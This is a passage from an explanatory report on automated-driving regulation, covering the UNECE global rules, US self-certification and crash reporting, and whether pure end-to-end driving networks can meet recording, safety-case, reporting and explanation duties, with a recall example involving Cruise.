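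The UN Regulation covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and small four-wheelers, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Manufacturers must present a safety case and run a safety management system, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems* adds that they must use credible test methods, including simulation and track tests, and that monitoring continues after launch. The draft global regulation also required vehicles to record safety-relevant data.

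CLEPA, the association of European car suppliers, describes the UN rules on automated driving as technology-neutral in *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026). A manufacturer could therefore seek approval for an end-to-end network if it can make a convincing safety case. The FIA, a motoring federation, calls the rules a beginning, not definitive validation of the technology, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*.

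US federal law relies mainly on self-certification and on action after something goes wrong. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards and don't need the type approval that the EU requires. States can require their own permits, as California does. Under a standing order, companies must report certain crashes to the federal regulator, NHTSA, which relaxed some of the reporting rules in 2025. Manufacturers must also report safety defects and recall the affected vehicles or equipment.

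These laws create several different duties, and a pure end-to-end system could meet most of them:

| Duty | Example | Can a pure end-to-end system comply? |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Store safety-relevant driving data | Yes, by storing sensor data and commands |
| Document | Present a safety case | Yes, but the argument is harder to make |
| Report | Tell the regulator about crashes and defects | Yes |
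| Explain a particular decision | None of the vehicle rules described here | Only with further tests, and perhaps not fully |

A recall report is the closest thing to a required explanation, because the manufacturer has to describe the defect. Cruise could write that its software had mistaken the impact for a side collision and therefore tried to pull over. The maker of a pure end-to-end network might only be able to write that its cars sometimes move after hitting someone and that it has retrained the network.
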